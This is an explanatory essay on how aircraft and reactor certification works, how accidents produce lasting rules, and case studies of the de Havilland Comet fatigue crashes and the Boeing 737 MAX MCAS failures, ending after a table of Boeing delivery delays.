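# Accidents with rushed new hardware and the lasting rules that followed

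## Certification, accidents and rules that only tighten

Certification is a regulator's confirmation, before a machine enters use, that its design meets safety rules. Airliners need it, and nuclear reactors need a licence, which is equivalent. Either can take years, even for a sound design. Accidents can also cause delays, because after a bad one a government may halt the use of every machine of the same type and write rules that slow every later design. A developer who skips certification therefore saves time now but risks losing time later, and it is not obvious whether the saving or the loss is larger. The question comes up in aviation, spaceflight, nuclear power and road vehicles, and it would come up on a larger scale if AI systems produced new hardware designs faster than regulators could examine them.

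Certification delay is the time a design waits for approval. Accident delay is the time lost to a stoppage, when a class of hardware may not be operated or built, plus the time lost to slower progress under the rules that follow. A bypass means putting hardware into use without the approval normally required, or with a weaker one.

### How an aircraft type wins approval

*How it Works* (2026), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, divides the agency's certification process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which allows the factory to build copies. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet. If the ordinary rules do not cover a feature of the aircraft, the agency can write special conditions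 for it, grant an exemption, or accept a different safeguard that gives equivalent safety.

In the third phase, the manufacturer drafts a plan for each regulation, naming the test, analysis, inspection or simulation that will show compliance, and the FAA agrees to it or asks for changes. The manufacturer then builds the aircraft, and its factory is audited. The next phase is testing, which the FAA calls the most rigorous. Inspectors check the prototypes, engineers review the data, and pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA then issues the type certificate and, finally, the production certificate.

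Europe's process is much the same and has four steps. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows five years for a large aircraft, with extensions if needed, and most of that time goes on demonstrating compliance. EASA's experts choose how closely to examine each item according to its risk. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* gives five to nine years for a wholly new type and three to five for an amended certificate, which covers a changed version of an approved aircraft.

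No regulator has enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA had a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. US law therefore lets it authorise outside people and organisations, including a manufacturer's own staff, to do some of the checking, which is called delegated certification. On its website in April 2020, a year into the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA traced the practice to the 1920s, denied that it let companies certify themselves, and said its own staff stayed directly involved with new features.

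### How a reactor wins a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. Nearly every American plant now running was licensed in two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit. According to the NRC, this application contains a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report, and financial and antitrust information. NRC staff review the application, an advisory committee of outside experts also reviews the safety case, and a hearing follows. Once it has the permit, the company can start building while it finishes the design and applies for an operating licence. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence that covers construction and, with conditions, operation. The exact requirements depend on the reactor's purpose and type, according to a guide from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a US group that argues for quicker licensing.

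The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) reported that the NRC estimated three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the older two-step route, assuming a high-quality application. The NRC has since finished reviews ahead of schedule. It reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and the permits for two Kairos Power test reactors in 18 months instead of 21 and 10 months instead of 14. These results are encouraging, but a construction permit is only half of the two-step route, and reviewing a test reactor is a smaller job than reviewing a power station.

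The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes time savings of up to eight months to parallel reviews, better management and changes in how the NRC works with its advisory committee, all under existing law. If that is right, some of the old delay came from how the agency organised its work, and a given level of safety does not require a fixed amount of certification delay.

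### What approval can and cannot catch

Aircraft certification checks a design against a list of requirements. EASA's examples include ground tests for bird strikes and fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads. Engineers run those tests because they already know that birds and fatigue can destroy an aircraft.

Much of the list comes from accidents. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things (2019)* recounts the collision of two airliners over Brooklyn in 1960, in much the same conditions as a similar accident four years earlier. After the second accident, the FAA published a full analysis of the causes, derived rules from it and made them mandatory. The paper attributes most of aviation's later safety record to that method. By 1989, two aircraft passing two miles apart were enough to trigger an inquiry as thorough as the one after Brooklyn.

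Nuclear rules have grown in a similar way. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme on fire safety, but new fire rules didn't follow until 1980, five years after the fire, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025).

A certificate is therefore good evidence that a design avoids known kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence that it avoids new ones. Special conditions are meant to cover novel features, but they help only if somebody recognises which feature is novel and imagines how it could fail. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the FAA plans to modernise its standing rules for large aircraft so that fewer designs need special conditions or exemptions. The agency expects safety to stay the same or improve, though it did not specify which conditions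 it would drop. Little is lost if the new rules only catch up with equipment that manufacturers already fit routinely.

Certification cannot eliminate delays from accidents, because nobody knows to check for some failures. Bypassing it exposes the public to those failures and also to known ones that an ordinary check would have caught.

### The regulatory ratchet

A regulatory ratchet is a pattern in which rules tighten after accidents and then loosen much more slowly or not at all. The name comes from a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction.

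Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) is an early source on the ratchet in safety rules. It studies what they called regulatory unreasonableness, and one chapter is titled "The Regulatory Ratchet". A 2016 Brookings chapter quotes their view that much of the excess comes from applying centrally written rules to businesses that differ in technology, attitudes and capabilities. At about the same time as the book, DeLong's *Repealing Rules* described regulation as having been "a one-way ratchet" for almost fifty years, since the debate was nearly always about adding controls rather than removing them.

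The economist Robert Higgs used the same image for government as a whole in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a short account for Econlib, an economics website, he writes that wars and depressions bring sudden expansions of government. When the crisis ends, much of the expansion is reversed, but some of it remains in statutes, court rulings and administrative habits, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. New York's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Crises also change opinion, he adds, and many people who had opposed large government in 1930 had accepted it by 1945.

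The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in a passage that Econlib (2014) reproduces, that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression, and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs's own table supports Cowen. Between 1913 and 1920 public spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 per cent of national output in Britain, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent in Sweden. By 1980 it had reached 43.0 per cent in Britain and 60.1 per cent in Sweden. A crisis can clearly trigger a jump in spending, but spending can grow as much or more for other reasons. Similarly, rules that tightened after an accident might have tightened anyway.

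### Why rules might tighten and stay tight

The usual explanation is that regulators are blamed more for one kind of mistake than for another. Carpenter and Ting, two political scientists, distinguish between approving a product that should never have reached the market and rejecting or delaying one that would have done good. The first mistake has identifiable victims, but people harmed by the second never learn what they missed. Econlib calls the result asymmetric accountability, under which it is rational for an official to guard against the visible error and neglect the invisible one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the US Food and Drug Administration, adds that the first error corrects itself because its harm is visible, whereas nothing reveals the second.

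The writer Jason Crawford (2023) quotes a former official at that agency whose team was ready in the early 1980s to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. This is one man's recollection, passed on by critics of the agency, but it shows the incentive affecting a decision when the science was not in dispute.

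Blame explains why rules are introduced, and they persist partly because they create jobs. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US federal officials halted studies at about a dozen leading research centres, and in 2001 they did the same at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study there. Crawford recounts that the institutions then hired administrators whose whole careers were in compliance. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, argues more generally that those who benefit from a rule oppose its repeal, as do the lawyers and suppliers who serve them and the regulators who wrote it. The many people a rule burdens each lose only a little, so few find it worthwhile to organise.

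That last step fits health insurance, Lee's subject, better than aircraft or reactors, where the direct costs fall on a handful of large companies. Coglianese and Kagan (2007), in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, assume the opposite, that the costs of a new rule usually fall on a few firms, which can organise to block or weaken it. They also note that some regulations favour existing firms over newer ones, which offers a way to reconcile the two views. A company that has already paid for its approval has less reason to want approval made cheaper for a rival. One would then expect established firms to tolerate strict rules for new designs but fight a backfit, which is a new requirement for hardware already approved, under construction or in operation.

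Critics of the ratchet have a fair amount of support. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who would tighten a rule after a disaster, but would never loosen one after a long quiet spell, have committed themselves to ever stricter rules. He adds that this is one influence among many and that regulation does sometimes weaken. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts the logic but rejects it as a description of reality, because special interests also weaken rules. Coglianese and Kagan point to the deregulation of major American industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Even Crawford, who believes in the ratchet, concedes that building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences seem to be exceptions.

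Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, also question the first half of the pattern. They note that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps brought no significant regulatory change, while the US acid rain programme began without a preceding crisis. They also repeat an earlier finding that the link between crisis and regulation is widely believed but hardly ever tested. Most of their own cases are ones where new rules did follow. Any list of famous accidents is biased towards such cases, because accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget.

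A rule's persistence alone does not show that it is excessive. A rule may last fifty years because it works or because nobody dared to remove it, and accidents would be rare in either case. Showing that it is excessive requires evidence that it now prevents little, or that another country is just as safe without it.

### Three effects of an accident

Writers often say an accident "set back" a technology without distinguishing between a stoppage, a permanent rule and abandonment. A stoppage begins and ends on known dates, so its length is easy to measure. A permanent rule slows every later design, and any estimate of the delay depends on a guess about how quickly those designs would otherwise have moved. Abandonment has no end date. A country may adopt a phaseout, which is a legal timetable for closing all its reactors, or customers may stop ordering. Abandonment is more likely where another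 technology can do the same job.

An accident can lead to a lasting rule without stopping the technology from flourishing. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Federal agents tracked down about 95 per cent of what the company had made. The next year Congress passed a law requiring new drugs to be approved before sale, and a form of that requirement still applies. Crawford describes the fifteen years after the law as the golden age of antibiotics.

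### Five questions to ask of each case

Five questions help to separate these effects and to judge how much the accident had to do with them.

1. Was the design hurried? If it was, slower work might have prevented the accident. If it was not, the case says little about haste.
2. Had it passed the checks of its day? An accident to a fully approved machine is evidence about the limits of certification, and only weak evidence about the danger of a bypass.
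3. How long did work stop? The answer should cover the whole class of hardware, since a single damaged machine can be out of use for years while its sisters carry on.
4. Which rules stayed, and did they apply only to new designs or also, as backfits, to old ones?
5. What else was pushing the same way? Rising costs, a cheaper rival or an existing political campaign can each produce a decline, or a law, for which the accident then gets the credit.

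American drug law shows why the fifth question matters. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children in Europe, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the demand for proof of effectiveness came instead from Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of drug prices, which was under way by 1959. His bill lacked the support to advance until he gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*.

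## The Comet jet airliner, 1952 to 1958

The British-built de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), put it into service on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day, so its cabin had to withstand a larger difference between inside and outside air pressure, about 8.25 pounds per square inch, or roughly 50% more than usual.

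Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a violent storm soon after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court of inquiry blamed either the gusts or the pilot's handling in them. On 10 January 1954 the Comet that had flown the first passenger service, G-ALYP, broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 on board. Lord Cohen, a judge, later led a public inquiry, and the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) sets out what happened next.

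BOAC stopped its Comet services at once. This first stoppage was voluntary, and the government left the aircraft's certificate in force. A committee drawn from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which handled certification for the government, listed the possible causes. These included faulty controls, gusts, fatigue in the wing, weak window panels and fire, which the committee thought most likely. De Havilland then modified the aircraft to guard against each one. The board's chairman told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

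Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, ten weeks after the accident, although nobody had found the cause and much of the wreckage was still on the seabed. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 on board. BOAC again stopped flying the type, and on 12 April the government told Parliament that it had withdrawn every Comet's certificate.

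### Fatigue and the water tank

Metal can carry a heavy steady load for years and still break under a lighter load repeated thousands of times. Each cycle lengthens a small crack until the remaining metal gives way. The higher the stress, meaning the force on each unit of area, the fewer cycles the metal survives. Steel can survive an unlimited number of cycles if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys generally cannot. An airliner's cabin goes through one cycle per flight, swelling slightly as the aircraft climbs and shrinking as it descends.

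Holes in the cabin's skin make fatigue worse. Tension in the skin has to pass around a window or hatch, which raises the stress at the edge, most of all at a tight corner, where it can be far higher than in plain sheet a few inches away. Engineers call this a stress concentration, and a bolt hole near the corner adds another.

After the Naples accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough, took over the investigation. On 18 April its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin by pressurising it repeatedly. His staff used water because it hardly compresses, so a burst does little damage and leaves the origin of the crack intact. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. They put a retired Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank with water both inside and outside the cabin, so that the weight of the water would not distort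 it. Then they raised and lowered the pressure while flexing the wings to imitate gusts.

G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, the cabin burst from a crack that had started at the corner of an escape-hatch window. It had lasted 3,060 flights in total, while de Havilland had expected 10,000. Real flying also involved vibration and landing loads that the tank test left out, so one of Hall's senior colleagues estimated the equivalent life in service at about 2,500 flights.

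That was still much longer than the two lost aircraft had lasted. G-ALYP had made 1,290 pressurised flights and G-ALYY only 900. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer told the inquiry that he was not entirely satisfied with fatigue as the explanation. The investigators replied that structures built to the same drawings vary widely in fatigue life. At high stress, the longest-lived may survive nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived, and among these three aircraft the ratio was a little over three.

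The wreckage gave stronger evidence. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. Paint marks and scratches showed that pieces of the cabin had hit the wings while the wings were still attached, so the cabin had failed first. Cohen therefore accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba accident. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so he concluded only that the same cause was possible there.

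### Why de Havilland's own test misled it

De Havilland had run its own fatigue test in 1953, on the front section of a cabin. The section survived about 18,000 cycles, roughly six times as many as G-ALYU later did, before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. After the Elba accident, de Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer still thought that this result removed any doubt about fatigue in the cabin. The chairman of the committee of early 1954 gave a different reason for worrying more about the wing than the cabin: the load on a cabin changes much less often.

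The fatigue test was misleading because de Havilland had already used the same section for a strength test at twice the working pressure. Under that load, the metal at the corners, where the stress was highest, stretched permanently by a very small amount. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed those spots. They then started every later cycle compressed, so the tension in them peaked at a lower level and they lasted longer. No Comet in service had been through this, and G-ALYU had never been subjected to more than one and a third times its working pressure.

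The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study of the accidents, treats the reuse of that section as the significant mistake. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report more cautiously calls it at least a partial explanation. The test section also lacked some of its windows, and a stiff bulkhead closed its open end near the windows that mattered, which may have changed the stresses around them. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier loading might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. Cohen found that reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

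### The story of the square windows

The crack that destroyed the Comet G-ALYP probably began at a small window in the roof that covered a radio aerial, and the crack in the tank test began at an escape hatch. Nobody knows where G-ALYY's cabin failed, or whether the cabin was the first part to fail, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out. The usual explanation is instead that the Comet crashed because its passenger windows were square, and the FAA's case study comes close to this by attributing the high stresses to "squarish" windows.

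The window corners mattered, but Cohen concluded that stress was too high around all the openings in the cabin, so any small local weakness could start a crack. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. Measurements at Farnborough suggested about 43,000 at the very edge, in a metal that breaks at around 65,000. Rounder passenger windows alone would not have solved this, and de Havilland's remedy included thicker skin as well as redesigned openings.

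The structure also had no way of stopping a crack once it had started. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports a later analysis which found that the Comet's shell could have survived a long, easily visible crack midway between the notches cut in its frames, but would have needed extra metal straps to survive a crack along the line of the notches.

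### Was the Comet rushed?

Some evidence suggests that the Comet was rushed. BOAC ordered it in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew, and de Havilland was competing to be first with a jet. But five and a half years passed between the start of design in September 1946 and the full certificate in early 1952. De Havilland also exceeded the rules, which required a cabin that could take twice its working pressure without breaking and a test to one and a third times working pressure. The company designed for two and a half times and tested to twice. Cohen found that it had followed good engineering practice and that nobody had been negligent.

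British certification rules did not require a fatigue test for cabins when the Comet was approved. Engineers had studied fatigue for more than a century, and wing failures around 1950 had led them to test wings for it. But until about mid-1952, when the Comet was already in service, they believed that a cabin able to withstand twice its working pressure was safe from fatigue. The Air Registration Board did not propose a repeated-pressure test until June 1953. The FAA notes that British rules already required a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely unlikely, so the Comet passed every specific test but turned out to violate this general rule. The case therefore shows what certification can miss, but it is weak evidence about the danger of bypassing it.

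The missing test would have taken much less time than the roughly four and a half years the Comet spent out of airline service. The burst on 24 June came less than ten weeks after Hall decided to build a tank. His team had exceptional resources and an aircraft that had already used up part of its life, so a manufacturer starting with a new cabin would have needed longer, but probably months rather than years.

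The return to service in March 1954 looks more hurried than the design. Cohen cleared the minister because expert bodies had advised him to allow it, and because no country routinely grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident. That is a fair defence by the standards of the day, but the decision to resume flights relied on a list of possible causes that did not include the true one. Waiting for more wreckage would probably have saved the 21 people who died off Naples, if fatigue did cause that accident.

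The inquiry also considered who should inspect the factory's work. De Havilland's inspectors did most of the inspecting under the board's supervision, but critics wanted inspectors who answered directly to the board. Cohen rejected the idea, arguing that manufacturers had to feel responsible for their own product. The same dispute arose again after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

### From whole-cabin tests to ageing aircraft

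The first lasting rule required full-scale fatigue testing. In November 1954 the Air Registration Board announced that it would require tank tests of complete cabins and that manufacturers would have to provide at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. A British rule of July 1956 added that the cabin used for fatigue tests could not already have been used in strength tests. The board had proposed a fatigue rule seven months before the Elba accident, so some rule was coming anyway, but the requirement for an unused cabin came directly from the Comet.

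The United States acted in the same year. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Miscellaneous Amendments Resulting from the 1955 Annual Airworthiness Review* (1956) required manufacturers to evaluate fatigue in an aircraft's structure, including its pressurised cabin, from 13 March 1956. They could choose between two approaches:

- **Safe life.** The manufacturer shows that a part will last for a set number of flights or hours without dangerous cracking, and the operator replaces it before then. De Havilland had designed the Comet this way.
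- **Fail-safe.** The manufacturer assumes that a part will break, and shows that the parts around it can carry the load until somebody notices. Boeing took this approach with its 707.

The same amendments relaxed some other rules. For example, they dropped a strength requirement for safety belts in sleeping berths as unrealistic and allowed a padded board instead.

Fail-safe design worked only if the manufacturer guessed correctly which part would break and inspectors found the damage in time. Wanhill and colleagues note that the rules did not at first require a full-scale test to check this. On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter lost half of its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, as it approached Lusaka in Zambia. All six people on board died.

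The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* explains how an approved fail-safe structure failed. Boeing had tested the tailplane of earlier 707s and shown that it could survive a broken attachment. The later model had a larger tailplane with an extra attachment, and Boeing relied on analysis and the old tests to approve it. Boeing also added a steel plate to stiffen the skin, which put more load on nearby fasteners. A crack started at one of those fasteners, away from where Boeing had expected trouble, and grew over roughly 7,200 flights. When the upper part of the beam broke, the rest could not hold. Inspectors then found cracks in 38 of the 521 aircraft of that model in service.

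In December 1978 the FAA introduced damage tolerance for new designs. Under this approach, engineers assume that cracks will occur, calculate or test how fast they will grow, and schedule inspections to catch them before they become dangerous. The Lusaka crash was only partly responsible for the change. Regulators and manufacturers were already discussing it, and the US Air Force had adopted its own version in the mid-1970s after an F-111 lost a wing in 1969. That aircraft had flown only 107 hours, and the wing failed because of an undetected manufacturing flaw almost an inch long.

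Another gap appeared as airliners grew old. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made 89,680 landings lost 18 feet of its cabin roof in flight. Many small cracks had joined along one seam, a pattern called widespread fatigue damage. It is especially dangerous because the neighbouring metal that should take over the load may also be cracked. The FAA tightened its damage-tolerance rule in 1998, citing further fatigue failures (Federal Register, 1998). A rule on widespread damage took effect only in January 2011, after work that Werfelman (2011) traces to the Aloha accident. Manufacturers must now use full-scale fatigue testing to set a limit on how long a large airliner can safely stay in service. Wanhill and colleagues regard this as in effect a return to safe life.

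These rules mostly became stricter over more than fifty years, which fits the idea of a regulatory ratchet. But they are weak evidence that the ratchet produces excessive rules, because the main changes followed failures that earlier rules had allowed, and each had a clear engineering reason.

### A lost market

The accidents badly hurt De Havilland's business. Its next model, the Comet 2, went only to military users. The redesigned Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, but the Boeing 707 followed on 26 October. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, twice as many as all the other versions combined, but the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 took most of the market. Cosgrove writes in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* that the Comet had been five years ahead of its competitors and that the British aircraft industry never recovered.

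The accidents probably explain how the Comet lost its lead better than they explain its rivals' later success. The Boeing 707 was much larger and grew out of a military transport, so it would have been a strong competitor even if no Comet had crashed. De Havilland also helped its rivals by publishing what it had learned and discussing it with companies abroad, which let them build safer cabins without suffering the same accidents.

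Jet travel as a whole lost much less. Airlines could still use propeller aircraft while the Comet was grounded, and other manufacturers were already developing jets. From about 1958 jets began to replace propeller airliners. Without the accidents, more people would surely have flown by jet in the mid-1950s, but the delay was at most a few years.

The lasting rules slowed later designs somewhat. Writing in the early 1990s, Cosgrove put the time from launching a new airliner to certifying it at four to five years, about a year longer than it had been two decades earlier, and attributed most of the increase to extra regulation and testing. That includes every kind of rule, so the fatigue rules alone must have added less time. Over the same period, jet airliners became far more common and much safer.

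## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2026

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service 65 years after the Comet, under a far more experienced certification system, and two of the aircraft crashed within two years. The MAX failed because one faulty sensor could make its software act on false readings. Engineers had known how to guard against that kind of fault for decades, whereas the Comet's designers had not learned to test for the way it failed. The MAX is therefore the best modern test case for hurried approval in a mature system.

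### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines that burned about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new replacement for the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead of replacing it.

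The FAA granted the MAX an amended type certificate on 8 March 2017, about five and a half years after the launch. That was roughly as long as the Comet took, and longer than the three to five years the FAA quotes for an amended certificate.

The main official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. The staff concluded that Boeing had sped up the programme and that everyone working on it could see the schedule pressure. The committee's Republicans called the work partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

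Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if simulator training turned out to be necessary. Boeing's managers therefore had a financial reason to play down anything that made the MAX seem different from older 737s.

### A small function that grew

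The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. When the nose is high, they add lift that tends to raise it further, so the controls feel lighter than the rules allow as the aircraft approaches a stall. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large.

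Boeing first designed MCAS for a handling problem in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. The system acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found a similar problem at low speed, where g-forces are weak and the tailplane has less effect. Boeing therefore removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

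After the change, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down. When the pilot corrected the pitch, MCAS would wait five seconds and push again, with no limit on repetitions.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and react within about four seconds. It therefore rated a false activation in normal flight as a moderate hazard, and the rules allow a system with that rating to rely on a single sensor. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also knew of a safer arrangement, because the MCAS on its military tanker compared two sensors.

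### How the change escaped full review

Under delegated certification, a unit of roughly 1,500 Boeing employees could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of about 40 people oversaw them. Lord Cohen had defended a similar arrangement in the Comet inquiry.

The FAA had first learned of MCAS as a modest extension of an existing 737 system, and it left much of the system's safety assessment to Boeing's unit. When Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, it did not send the agency certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements later told investigators that they had not known. Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed while those officials still had the earlier version in mind.

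*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. The House staff went further and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. They argued that the rules needed fixing because an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

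Given the Inspector General's finding, the MAX had the certificate that the law required and did not formally bypass approval. But the final version of MCAS never received the review that its power over the aircraft warranted. The case therefore falls somewhere between the Comet and a machine that enters service unapproved. A full review would probably have caught the fault, because safety analysts routinely check what happens when one sensor fails.

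### Two crashes and a long grounding

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings on a flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut electric power to the tailplane. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

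The FAA responded by reminding pilots of an existing emergency procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. MCAS had activated four times. The crew had cut power to the tailplane, but at high speed they could not turn the tailplane back by hand, and they switched the power on again.

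Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, but the captain of the flight that crashed had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, and Ethiopian Airlines' training had a good reputation among American pilots.

China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the United States followed two days later. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. China accepted the repairs in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX again until January 2023, 46 months after the grounding began. Safety probably explains only part of the difference, because China and the United States were in a trade dispute and Chinese airlines needed few extra aircraft during the pandemic.

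Boeing's direct costs came to about $20 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and building aircraft more slowly than planned. That figure excludes cancelled orders and sales lost to Airbus. Boeing stopped producing the MAX from January to May 2020.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main provisions apply at successive stages of an approval:

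1. **Disclosure.** A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the pilots. It must also report later changes to that system, and hiding them can bring penalties.
2. **Limits on delegation.** For critical or novel features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets company staff approve the safety assessment.
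3. **Independence of company staff.** The FAA approves each employee who will act on its behalf. These employees may speak directly to the agency, and managers who interfere with them face penalties.
4. **Cockpit alerts.** From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless its alerting system ranked warnings by urgency and helped the crew deal with them in order.
5. **Safety management.** Manufacturers must run a formal system for finding and reducing hazards, which the FAA then monitors.

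The first two provisions directly address the failure over MCAS. The fourth soon caused trouble because Boeing was still waiting for approval of the smaller MAX 7 and larger MAX 10, which both used the old 737 alerting system. In December 2022, just as the rule was due to take effect, Congress exempted both models. In return, it required Boeing to make two cheaper changes, improving the angle-of-attack system and giving pilots a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly built 737s must have these changes from October 2027 and existing MAXs by October 2029.

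### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not put its four bolts back. The fault was in production rather than design, so stricter checks on new designs would not have prevented the accident.

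The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and capped MAX production at 38 a month. For over a year the cap made little difference, since a strike and Boeing's own quality problems kept output below it. Boeing reached 38 around May 2025, and in October the FAA agreed to raise the cap to 42 (Boeing, 2025). By mid-2026 Boeing was moving to 47 (Boeing, 2026), still below the 52 a month it had built before the Ethiopian crash.

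In September 2025, the FAA also let Boeing's staff resume part of the final approval of each new MAX, which the agency had taken over in 2019. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* describes the change. The work covers checks on individual aircraft as they leave the factory, but the 2020 limits on delegating design approval remain. Within a few years, officials loosened restrictions that they could lift themselves, which counts against the strictest version of the regulatory ratchet.

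### Why the later models took so long

Boeing's next three airliners are all six or more years behind their original dates.

| Model | First planned service | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAX 7 | 2019 | FAA approval on 3 August 2026; first delivery expected in 2027 |
| MAX 10 | 2020 | FAA approval on 20 October 2026; first delivery expected by 2027 |
| 777X | 2020 | No approval yet; Emirates expects its first aircraft near the end of 2027 |

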